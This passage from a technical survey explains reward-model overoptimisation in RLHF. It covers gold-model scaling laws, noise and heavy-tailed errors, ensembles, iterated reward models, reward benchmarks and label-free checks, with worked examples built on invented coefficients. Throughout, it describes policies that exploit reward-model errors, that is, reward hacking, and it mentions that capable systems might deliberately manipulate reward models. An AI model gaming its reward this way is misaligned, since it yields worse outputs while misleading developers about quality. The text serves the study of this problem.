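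4. Optimise a policy against one of the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
5. Score the resulting replies with the gold model.

Collecting enough human judgments to fit precise curves would have been very expensive, but the gold model could score any number of replies. The team set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

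They found that two simple formulas described the gold score. Both use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how much the gold score gains from optimisation, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the curve bends back down. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

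The table shows an example of best-of-n sampling with invented coefficients, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and a proxy score assumed to rise by 1.25 for each unit of $d$. In the real experiments, the proxy scores were only roughly linear in $d$ and were harder to predict than the gold scores.

| n | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
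| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 3.04 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 3.95 |

The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples. Drawing 60,000 samples instead takes more than 40 times as much computation and produces slightly worse replies. A developer who saw only the last column would think the extra samples had helped.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with 60,000, and the formula predicted the outcome well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

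For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, also invented, the KL divergence at the peak is about 20, which best-of-n would need over a billion samples to reach. In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold scores against proxy scores.

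### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

As the proxy's number of parameters grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data did not make up for the shortage. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, whereas one pass through 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

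A larger policy had less to gain from optimisation because it started from a higher gold score. It did not appear to exploit the proxy faster, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The most surprising result was that, at a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Developers add this penalty because the proxy is imperfect, but it only made the policy stop changing sooner, as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

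One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy's highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Individual questions don't follow the curves closely, but this one shows that a larger search can find an answer with a higher proxy score and a lower gold score.

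### Noise that has nothing to do with quality

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The simplest explanation is noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error with an average of zero:

$$\hat r = r^* + z$$

If both parts follow a normal distribution, the expected true reward at a given proxy score is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of $r^*$ and $\hat r$ divided by the variance of $\hat r$. Since $z$ is unrelated to $r^*$, that covariance is just $\mathrm{Var}(r^*)$, which gives

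$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \hat r = c] = \mathbb{E}[r^*] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(z)}\,\big(c - \mathbb{E}[r^*]\big)$$

If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, the slope is 0.8. A reply with a proxy score 3 points above average then has an expected true reward only 2.4 points above average. With an error variance of 4, its expected true reward is only 0.6 points above average. The proxy overstates the gain, but because the slope is always positive, selecting for a higher proxy score never lowers the expected true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the fall in their gold scores must have another cause.

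Independent noise does even less harm when training uses a KL penalty. The exact solution multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, which splits into $e^{r^*/\lambda}$ and $e^{z/\lambda}$. The noise factor $e^{z/\lambda}$ is on average the same for good and bad replies, so the average true reward is the same as with a perfect proxy. The noise only makes the policy move further from its starting point.

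### Heavy-tailed errors

These arguments hold only if very large errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when they are not. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Suppose the proxy score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for any $t$ above 1.

| Change to the policy | Rise in average proxy score | KL divergence |
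|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of replies score above 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 per cent of replies score above 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.002 |

The policy can get the same increase from ever rarer replies with ever higher scores, while the KL divergence approaches zero. If these high scores come from errors, almost every reply is as good as before and the true reward barely changes, however high the average proxy score. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, making 0.01 per cent of replies score above 10,000 would raise the average by only 1.0 and require a KL divergence of 1.0.

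Kwa and colleagues state that weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward rise without limit if the true reward has no upper bound and the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Their published proof is circular, but the split into two factors gives the same result whenever the required averages are finite.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked approximately normal in most tests, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one for 1 per cent of replies would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 13. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

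### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that the gold score fell because the proxy's errors were related to true quality. One of their examples, worked out here, shows how the score can fall even when the errors average zero and have no heavy tails. True quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for replies more than 1 point from the average in either direction. For the replies in between, it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2.

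| Proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.29 |

Many replies with a proxy score of 2 really are that good. But replies with a true quality of 4 are so rare that nearly every reply with a proxy score of 4 is a mediocre one that the proxy has overrated. At even higher proxy scores, the expected true quality recovers towards 1, although the paper gives the limit as 0.

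Optimisation can also create such errors by moving the policy away from the replies on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may have learned that length is good without limit. A policy trained on that proxy will eventually write answers too long to be useful, and Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments. They expect such drift to explain most of the fall in gold scores, and hence most of $\beta$, but they did not isolate its effect experimentally.

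According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), direct preference optimization and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, deteriorate in much the same way when the policy moves further from its starting point.

### Calculating the gain before training

If a developer knows how the proxy and the true reward score the starting policy's replies, the effect of ideal training can be calculated in advance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward from optimising a proxy $\hat r$ is

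$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\!\left(r^*,\; \frac{e^{\hat r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[e^{\hat r/\lambda}]}\right)$$

The fraction is the factor by which training multiplies a reply's probability. The true reward rises if the replies with the largest factors tend to be good, and falls if they tend to be bad.

The table applies the formula to the four ibuprofen replies, each of which starts with a probability of 25 per cent. The true reward weights helpfulness and honesty equally. The two proxies put weights of 0.8 and 0.9 on helpfulness. Each cell gives the average true reward after training.

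| KL penalty weight $\lambda$ | Trained on the true reward | Proxy with 0.8 on helpfulness | Proxy with 0.9 on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| 3 | 7.14 | 6.98 | 6.87 |
| 1 | 8.05 | 7.41 | 6.85 |
| 0.2 | 8.50 | 8.36 | 6.31 |

The 0.9 proxy produces overoptimisation because it ranks the fluent but wrong reply C slightly above the careful reply A. Light training still improves the average, mainly by making refusals rarer. With a weak penalty, however, the policy comes to favour C so heavily that it ends up worse than it began.

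Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the loss from using a proxy grows as the penalty weakens. This holds for the 0.9 proxy but not for the 0.8 proxy, whose loss rises from 0.16 to 0.64 and then falls to 0.14. The 0.8 proxy still ranks A first, so strong optimisation eventually finds the best reply despite the wrong weights. With a weak penalty, the loss depends mostly on which reply the proxy ranks first.

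In the experiments, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain, though weaker penalties required more. A developer without labels can use this estimate to forecast the proxy reward, but forecasting the true reward requires true scores for the samples.

The paper also compares real methods with the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well below it. The comparison used the same reward model for optimisation and evaluation, so it shows how efficiently each method raises the score, not whether the replies improve. In the gold-model experiments, best-of-n also reached the point of overoptimisation at a lower KL divergence.

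### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all possible replies is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

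$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ applies even to a perfect reward model. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ replies, and in this model they give no information about the rest. At best, a policy can choose the top reply among those compared, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

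If the data are the bottleneck, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the possible gain by only about 12 per cent. The formula also suggests optimising until $K$ is about $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

Suppose a proxy scored each reply at its expected true reward, given the data. It would score an unfamiliar reply as average, and optimising it could make the expected true reward level off but never fall. Overoptimisation happens only when a reward model gives high scores that its data don't justify.

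Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, which is too close to the result for $\sqrt{\log M}$ to tell the two apart. When they made the labels noisy, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

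The evidence for slow growth is good, but the cause of that growth is less certain. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, going from two prompts to 1,000. The improvement may therefore come partly from the greater variety of prompts. They also tested the proxies on new prompts whose replies appeared in none of the comparisons, so the proxies must have generalised in a way that the theory represents only through $p$. They have not yet tested the formula on human preferences or by training a policy.

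### Combining several reward models

A reply that exploits an error in one reward model may not get a high score from another. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table uses invented scores and sets the multiple to 0.5, the value that worked best in their experiments.

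| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful and full | 8, 8, 7, 8, 7 | 7.6 | 7 | 7.48 |
| C: fluent and wrong | 9, 9, 8, 9, 3 | 7.6 | 3 | 4.88 |

The mean doesn't distinguish between the two replies. Both other rules select A because one of the five proxies detected the problem with C.

The gold model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the main proxies had 44 million. At 12,500 samples (a KL divergence of about 8.4), ensembles scored roughly 30 per cent higher on the gold model than single proxies on average. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the gain was about 75 per cent. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in this range, but taking the mean led to some when the labels were noisy. Part of the gain may come from measuring at the end of the search, where the gold score reached with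 a single proxy can already have fallen from its peak.

Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without noticeably lowering the final gold score. With a single proxy, removing overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, which lowered that score considerably. In this experiment, a small penalty was more useful than Gao and colleagues' results suggest.

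An ensemble of reward models, like a panel of judges, can't detect an error that all its members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members were built on separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in their fine-tuning, but policies could still exploit the whole ensemble. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the average of $n$ reward models approaches the ideal reward model, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, but they assume that the models' errors average out to zero.

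*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that running several large reward models also takes more memory and computation, and proposes estimating the uncertainty from a single trained reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other methods that share one language model among several scoring layers, or average the parameters of several reward models into one. These savings may have a drawback, since scorers that share most of their parameters have less scope to disagree.

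### Stopping early and refreshing the reward model

Stopping at the peak would avoid overoptimisation without changing the reward model, but the proxy score doesn't show where the peak is. The formula from Aouad and colleagues is only a rough guide, because it depends on $p$, which nobody knows for a real set of prompts. With 100,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is 11.5 if $p$ is 1 and 6.9 if $p$ is 0.01. For best-of-n, these values correspond to about 270,000 and 2,700 samples.

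Another option is to pause training, collect new comparisons on the policy's current replies and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the earlier values of 0.5 and 0.2, a single round peaks at a gold score of 0.90. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give 2.14. The four-round figure assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers had not tested these assumptions.

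A later simulation with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), found smaller benefits from repetition. Overoptimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach because it did not carry over behaviour learned from earlier reward models, but it also limited how far the policy could improve.

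New comparisons cost money. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that aims to update the reward model without them. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states. After each training step, it treats the highest- and lowest-scored replies to a prompt as preferred and rejected, and updates a small part of the reward model on these pseudo-labels. The table gives win rates judged by language models, adjusted for length in the chat column.

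| Reward model during training | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The summaries in the middle row became much worse, which shows the danger of training a reward model on its own judgements. R2M avoided this. By the end of training, its reward model agreed with the preference labels on 78.6 per cent of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 72.3 per cent for the frozen one. Those labels derive from GPT-4's ratings, so the increase doesn't show closer agreement with people. The method also can't correct a mistake that the reward model makes consistently. If the model always wrongly scores reply C above reply A, its pseudo-labels will repeat the error.

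### What a gold model cannot show

For the sponge riddle, with 30,000 samples, the small proxy selected a reply about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this reply 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the standard answer, "A sponge", so the pothole reply was better by the experiment's definition.

A gold model also can't reveal errors that it shares with the proxy. Suppose the gold model uses the 0.9 weighting from the ibuprofen table, and a proxy learns it perfectly. Training with a penalty weight of 0.2 would raise the average gold score from 5.90 to 8.25. The experiment would show no overoptimisation, even though the true reward would fall from 6.50 to 6.31.

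This kind of overlap is likely. The gold model and the proxies in the original experiment all had the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models may make their setting differ from the real one. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, which should reduce the overlap but not remove it, because model families train on much of the same web text. The overlap probably makes gold-model experiments underestimate overoptimisation, but nobody can measure by how much without the true reward.

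The original experiment's labels are also unrealistic, because they always favour the reply with the higher gold score, even when the two scores are almost equal. Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. Coste and colleagues imitated this disagreement by reversing a quarter of the labels at random, and Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them.

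Neither method reproduces systematic human errors, such as missing the mistake in a fluent medical answer. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it doesn't capture the gap between people's labels and their intentions, since a gold model has no intentions apart from its scores.

Their policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The researchers cautioned that more capable systems might one day do so, and that the fitted curves might then no longer hold.

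## Checking a reward model without correct answers

Gold-model experiments show how overoptimisation works in general, but a developer about to train a policy needs to know whether to trust a particular reward model. Without correct answers to the questions that matter, the developer has to check the model against other evidence, such as questions with known answers, deliberate edits to a response, demonstrations, or a small expert-marked sample.

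### Benchmarks of labelled responses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones. The reward model passes if it scores the right one highest, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. The last column gives the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the paper.

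| Domain | Prompts | How the team established the right response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree, with spot checks | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | Majority voting, then manual checks | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied a rubric, then people checked | 96.7% |
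| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses came from altered prompts | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Manual checks | 81.2% |

Prompts in Ties, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

The Skywork model averages 84.1 per cent, which *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed among the best results in June 2026. Xie and colleagues reported 86.9 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet and learned criteria, but scores from different papers are hard to compare. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties. Leaving it out of Malik and colleagues' results would lower Claude Opus 4 from 76.5 to 75.0 and raise a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model from 74.7 to 76.1, reversing their order.

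A reward model with a low score makes mistakes on the kinds of question in the benchmark. A high score shows that the model agrees with the benchmark's labels, which on factual questions largely means agreeing with two language models.

### Do benchmark scores predict results?

Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses to each question from a Tülu 3 model and had 113 reward models pick the best. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks on seven other benchmarks. The 113 models varied widely in quality, so the correlation may be weaker among the few leading models that a developer would choose between.

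Results after reinforcement learning were harder to predict. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with PPO against 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but among those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 per cent on the benchmark, the score made little difference to the policy. Some of the highest-scoring ones barely improved the policy, apparently because they started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama than the policy did. The team therefore recommends copying a good reward model's training recipe rather than using the model itself.

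Earlier benchmarks had similar problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that the developers of another benchmark, RMB, found only a weak link between accuracy on pairs and the quality of the resulting assistant.

Training also requires more than picking the best response. GRPO compares every response with its group's average, so the order of the weaker ones matters too. On *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which uses long research reports, one reward model picked the best of four reports 52 per cent of the time but put all four in the right order only 24 per cent. Random guessing would give 25 and 4 per cent respectively.

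Two reward models with the same score can behave differently. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a frozen vision-language model to score image captions. Each probe learned to prefer a web caption to an edited copy that, for example, changed a red fence to a blue one. They trained one probe on edits that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could easily detect, and another on edits that CLIP mostly missed.

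The two probes scored almost the same on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7 and 60.3 per cent, but they differed on parts of another benchmark, VL-RewardBench. The second probe did better on the hallucination questions, with 78.4 per cent to the first's 72.0, and worse on the reasoning questions, with 56.8 per cent to 63.4. The hallucination gap is unlikely to be chance with 749 pairs, but the reasoning gap is less certain because there were only 317.

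In another experiment, the team retrained a probe on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own outputs, which automatic checkers had marked as right or wrong. When this probe chose among captions, the share that mentioned objects missing from the picture was 5.1 points lower than in the policy's ordinary output. But the probe scored 61.5 per cent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9 and 68.2 for two earlier probes. The abstract reports lower scores on every reward benchmark, though the score of one retrained version, at a different model size, rose from 68.0 to 69.0.

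The same checker supplied the caption labels and measured the improvement, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. Li and colleagues advise developers to test how well a reward model chooses among samples from their own policy. For a question like the ibuprofen one, someone would have to judge those samples.

### Tests that need no labels

A developer can find some errors without knowing the correct score for any response. The developer changes a response or a judge's prompt in a way that should have a predictable effect, then checks whether that effect occurs.

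| Change | Expected result | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword or reformat reply A | No change in score | The score depends on style | Giving every reply the same score would also pass |
| Make reply A deny that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | A lower score | The reward model misses or ignores this error | It may still miss the policy's own errors |
| Swap the order in which a judge sees A and C | The same winner | The judge has a position bias | The judge may prefer the wrong reply in both orders |

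How much a change in score matters depends on the score gaps between candidates. If rewording a reply moves its score by 0.5 and the top two of 16 samples differ by 0.2, the wording may decide which sample the system keeps.

RM-Bench uses labelled pairs to test reward models for sensitivity to style. In its hard pairs, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for many reward models. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9 per cent on the easy pairs and 42.1 on the hard ones, which is worse than chance. A newer one with 3 billion parameters scored 91.5 and 67.8. Their RewardBench 2 scores were almost the same, at 75.3 and 74.7, despite the 26-point difference on hard pairs. The best model in the comparison scored 93.5 per cent on hard pairs, so this weakness can be largely overcome.

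Measuring the correlation between score and length needs no labels. In Li and colleagues' study, two probes had the same kind of training, but the smaller one got 99.8 per cent of the safety and bias pairs right and the larger one got 18.7 per cent. The smaller probe's scores tended to fall with length, while the larger one's tended to rise. Someone who saw only the smaller probe's accuracy might have concluded that it measured safety.

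Planted errors are easy to produce but may not resemble real ones. Li and colleagues' probes distinguished original captions from edited copies with 82 to 99.6 per cent accuracy, depending on how many words had changed. But when probes trained on such edits chose among the policy's own captions, the chosen captions were no better than the policy's ordinary output. Robustness to one kind of change also doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Most of the label-free methods that Canavan and colleagues tested were robust to odd punctuation but not to the inclusion of a professor's opinion.

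A judge can also contradict itself by preferring reply A to B, B to C and C to A. If quality lies on a single scale, at least one of these preferences is wrong. A reward model that gives each reply a single score never produces such a cycle, even if its scores are bad.

### Comparing rankings of policies

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, propose checking whether a reward model ranks whole policies correctly. Their measure is the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It uses pairs of trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions, with one from an expert and one from a weaker policy:

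1. Use the expert's trajectories to estimate $Q^E(s, a)$, the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as the expert would.
2. Train a policy $\pi_1$ to imitate the weaker trajectories.
3. Move it towards the expert in steps:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^E(s, a)/\alpha}$$

4. Keep $K$ policies from this sequence, ranked from earliest to latest.
5. Run each policy from the same starting points, add up the reward that the candidate reward model gives it, and rank the policies by their totals.
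6. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings and average it over the starting points.

With no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between policy $k$'s two ranks. With five policies, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9. If the candidate ranks them 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, with 5 as the best, the correlation is only 0.3. Training on that reward could stop well short of the expert, since the third policy scores highest.

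Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on a gridworld, where an agent must find a key and open a door, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They built five rewards of known quality. The last column shows an earlier measure, TAC, which compares preferences between pairs.

| Candidate reward | PPAC, gridworld | PPAC, HalfCheetah | TAC, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
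| True reward with potential shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Constant or random | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1 |

PPAC put the rewards in the right order on both tasks, while TAC couldn't separate the first four.

The method assumes that every update improves the policy. The paper claims to prove this, but the assumption can fail when a task has several steps. Suppose an agent can take a safe route worth 5 or a hard route worth 10 if completed and 0 otherwise. The current policy picks the hard route half the time but completes it only 1 per cent of the time, for an average of 2.55. The expert always completes the hard route, so an update with $\alpha = 5$ raises the chance of choosing it to 73 per cent, but the completion rate rises only to 7 per cent. The average falls to 1.85, yet PPAC would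 rank the updated policy higher.

A single reply has no later steps, so the problem disappears. But $Q^E$ is then just a reward inferred from demonstrations, and is as ambiguous as any other such reward. Wang and colleagues did not test PPAC on text. They acknowledge that a high score is reassuring only for situations the trajectories cover. A low score could mean that the reward model is bad or that the demonstrator was not an expert.

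### Correcting an average with an anchor set

A few hundred trusted labels can show how far a cheap scorer is off on average. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines $N$ unlabelled responses $u_i$ with $n$ labelled responses $v_j$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(u_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[y_j - f(v_j)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the proxy score and $y_j$ the trusted label. The first term is the average proxy score, and the second corrects it by the average error on the anchor set.

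Suppose a judge marks 20,000 replies to medical questions as acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0) and accepts 81 per cent. A pharmacist then marks another 400 replies, drawn at random from the same source.

| | Pharmacist accepts | Pharmacist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 260 | 60 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 68 |

Of these 400, the judge accepts 320 and the pharmacist 272. The correction is therefore (272 − 320)/400 = −0.12, and the corrected estimate is 69 per cent. Its variance is approximately

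$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y - f)}{n}$$

| Method | Share of acceptable replies | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 81% | ±0.5 points |
| Pharmacist alone | 68% | ±4.6 points |
| Both | 69% | ±4.0 points |

The judge alone gives a precise estimate that is about 12 points too high. Combining its verdicts with the pharmacist's labels is only slightly more precise than using the labels alone, because this judge is wrong on 18 per cent of replies. Its 20,000 verdicts improve precision about as much as 115 extra labels would. If it were wrong on only 5 per cent, the margin of error would shrink to 2.2 points, which would take more than 1,600 labels without the judge. A later version of the method multiplies the judge's scores by a factor chosen to minimise the variance, so a poor judge has little influence.

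The correction changes only the average score, so best-of-n would still pick the same replies. An anchor set is more useful for comparing two policies or deciding when to stop training. It also has to come from the policy being tested, because training may teach a policy to make exactly the errors that the judge misses, and labels collected before training would not show those errors.

### When a unanimous panel is wrong

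Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to identify the individual verdicts on which a panel of judges is likely to be wrong, without using labels. Their risk score, SCUR, starts from a model of each judge's log-odds:

$$\mathrm{logit}\, p_{ijc} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}$$

Here $p_{ijc}$ is judge $j$'s probability that answer A is better on item $i$ under condition $c$, such as a swapped order or a stricter rubric. The term $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference, $a_j$ is how strongly the judge follows it, and $b_j$ is the judge's general leaning towards A. The condition's effect is $\delta_c$ on the whole panel and $\kappa_{jc}$ on that judge. The last term is noise.

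SCUR uses three warning signs:

- The model's average prediction is close to 50 per cent.
- Individual judges are uncertain, or differ from what the other judges' responses predict.
- Changing the order or rubric would have a large effect on the item's predicted probabilities.

Ba and colleagues convert each sign into a percentile, $z^U$, $z^C$ and $z^S$, by comparing the item with a set of unlabelled reference items. They then combine the percentiles:

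$$\mathrm{SCUR} = 1 - \big[(1 - z^U)(1 - z^C)(1 - z^S)\big]^{1/3}$$

In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, every judge chose answer A but the human had chosen B. The percentiles for the first two signs were unremarkable, at 0.652 and 0.482. The third was so close to 1 that SCUR came to 0.967, which flagged the verdict for review despite the unanimous vote. However, the third sign uses the fitted average effects of each change, so it doesn't directly measure how much the judges' verdicts changed on that comparison.

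Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 26.9 per cent of the time on average. Among the half of the verdicts with the lowest SCUR, 14.7 per cent were wrong, compared with 17.4 per cent when the best of four simpler measures was used to select the half. When a wrong verdict and a right one had the same votes from the same judges, SCUR was higher for the wrong one 69.3 per cent of the time. On Chatbot Arena, however, "wrong" means only that the panel disagreed with a human preference.

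Unanimity is strong evidence only if the judges' errors are independent. If five judges are each 80 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that on 10 per cent of questions all five lack the same fact and give the same wrong answer, while their other errors are independent and each judge is still 80 per cent accurate overall. A unanimous verdict is then right only 83 per cent of the time.

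Ba and colleagues attribute such shared errors to overlapping training data, similar preference training and common ideas of good style. SCUR can detect some of these errors, but its $q_i$ measures what the panel prefers, which may not be correct. If the judges confidently make the same mistake under every condition, all three warning signs can stay low. Ba and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low score as a guarantee.

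### How labels enter "label-free" results

A method that trains without labels may still depend on them if researchers use labels to choose its settings. Two examples in the table show this happening in ordinary evaluations.

| Choice | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Li and colleagues chose each probe's layer on a labelled benchmark | With one model, the chosen layer beat the last by 5.8 points |
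| Prompt | Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each judge and reported the better result | A developer without labels wouldn't know which prompt to use |
| Stopping point | Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from PPO training | The final policy may be worse |
| Direction of a probe | Burns and colleagues chose the direction that was more accurate on the test questions | A probe that is right 30 per cent of the time becomes one that is right 70 per cent of the time |

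Trying many settings also inflates the best result, as when Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 directions on their test pairs.

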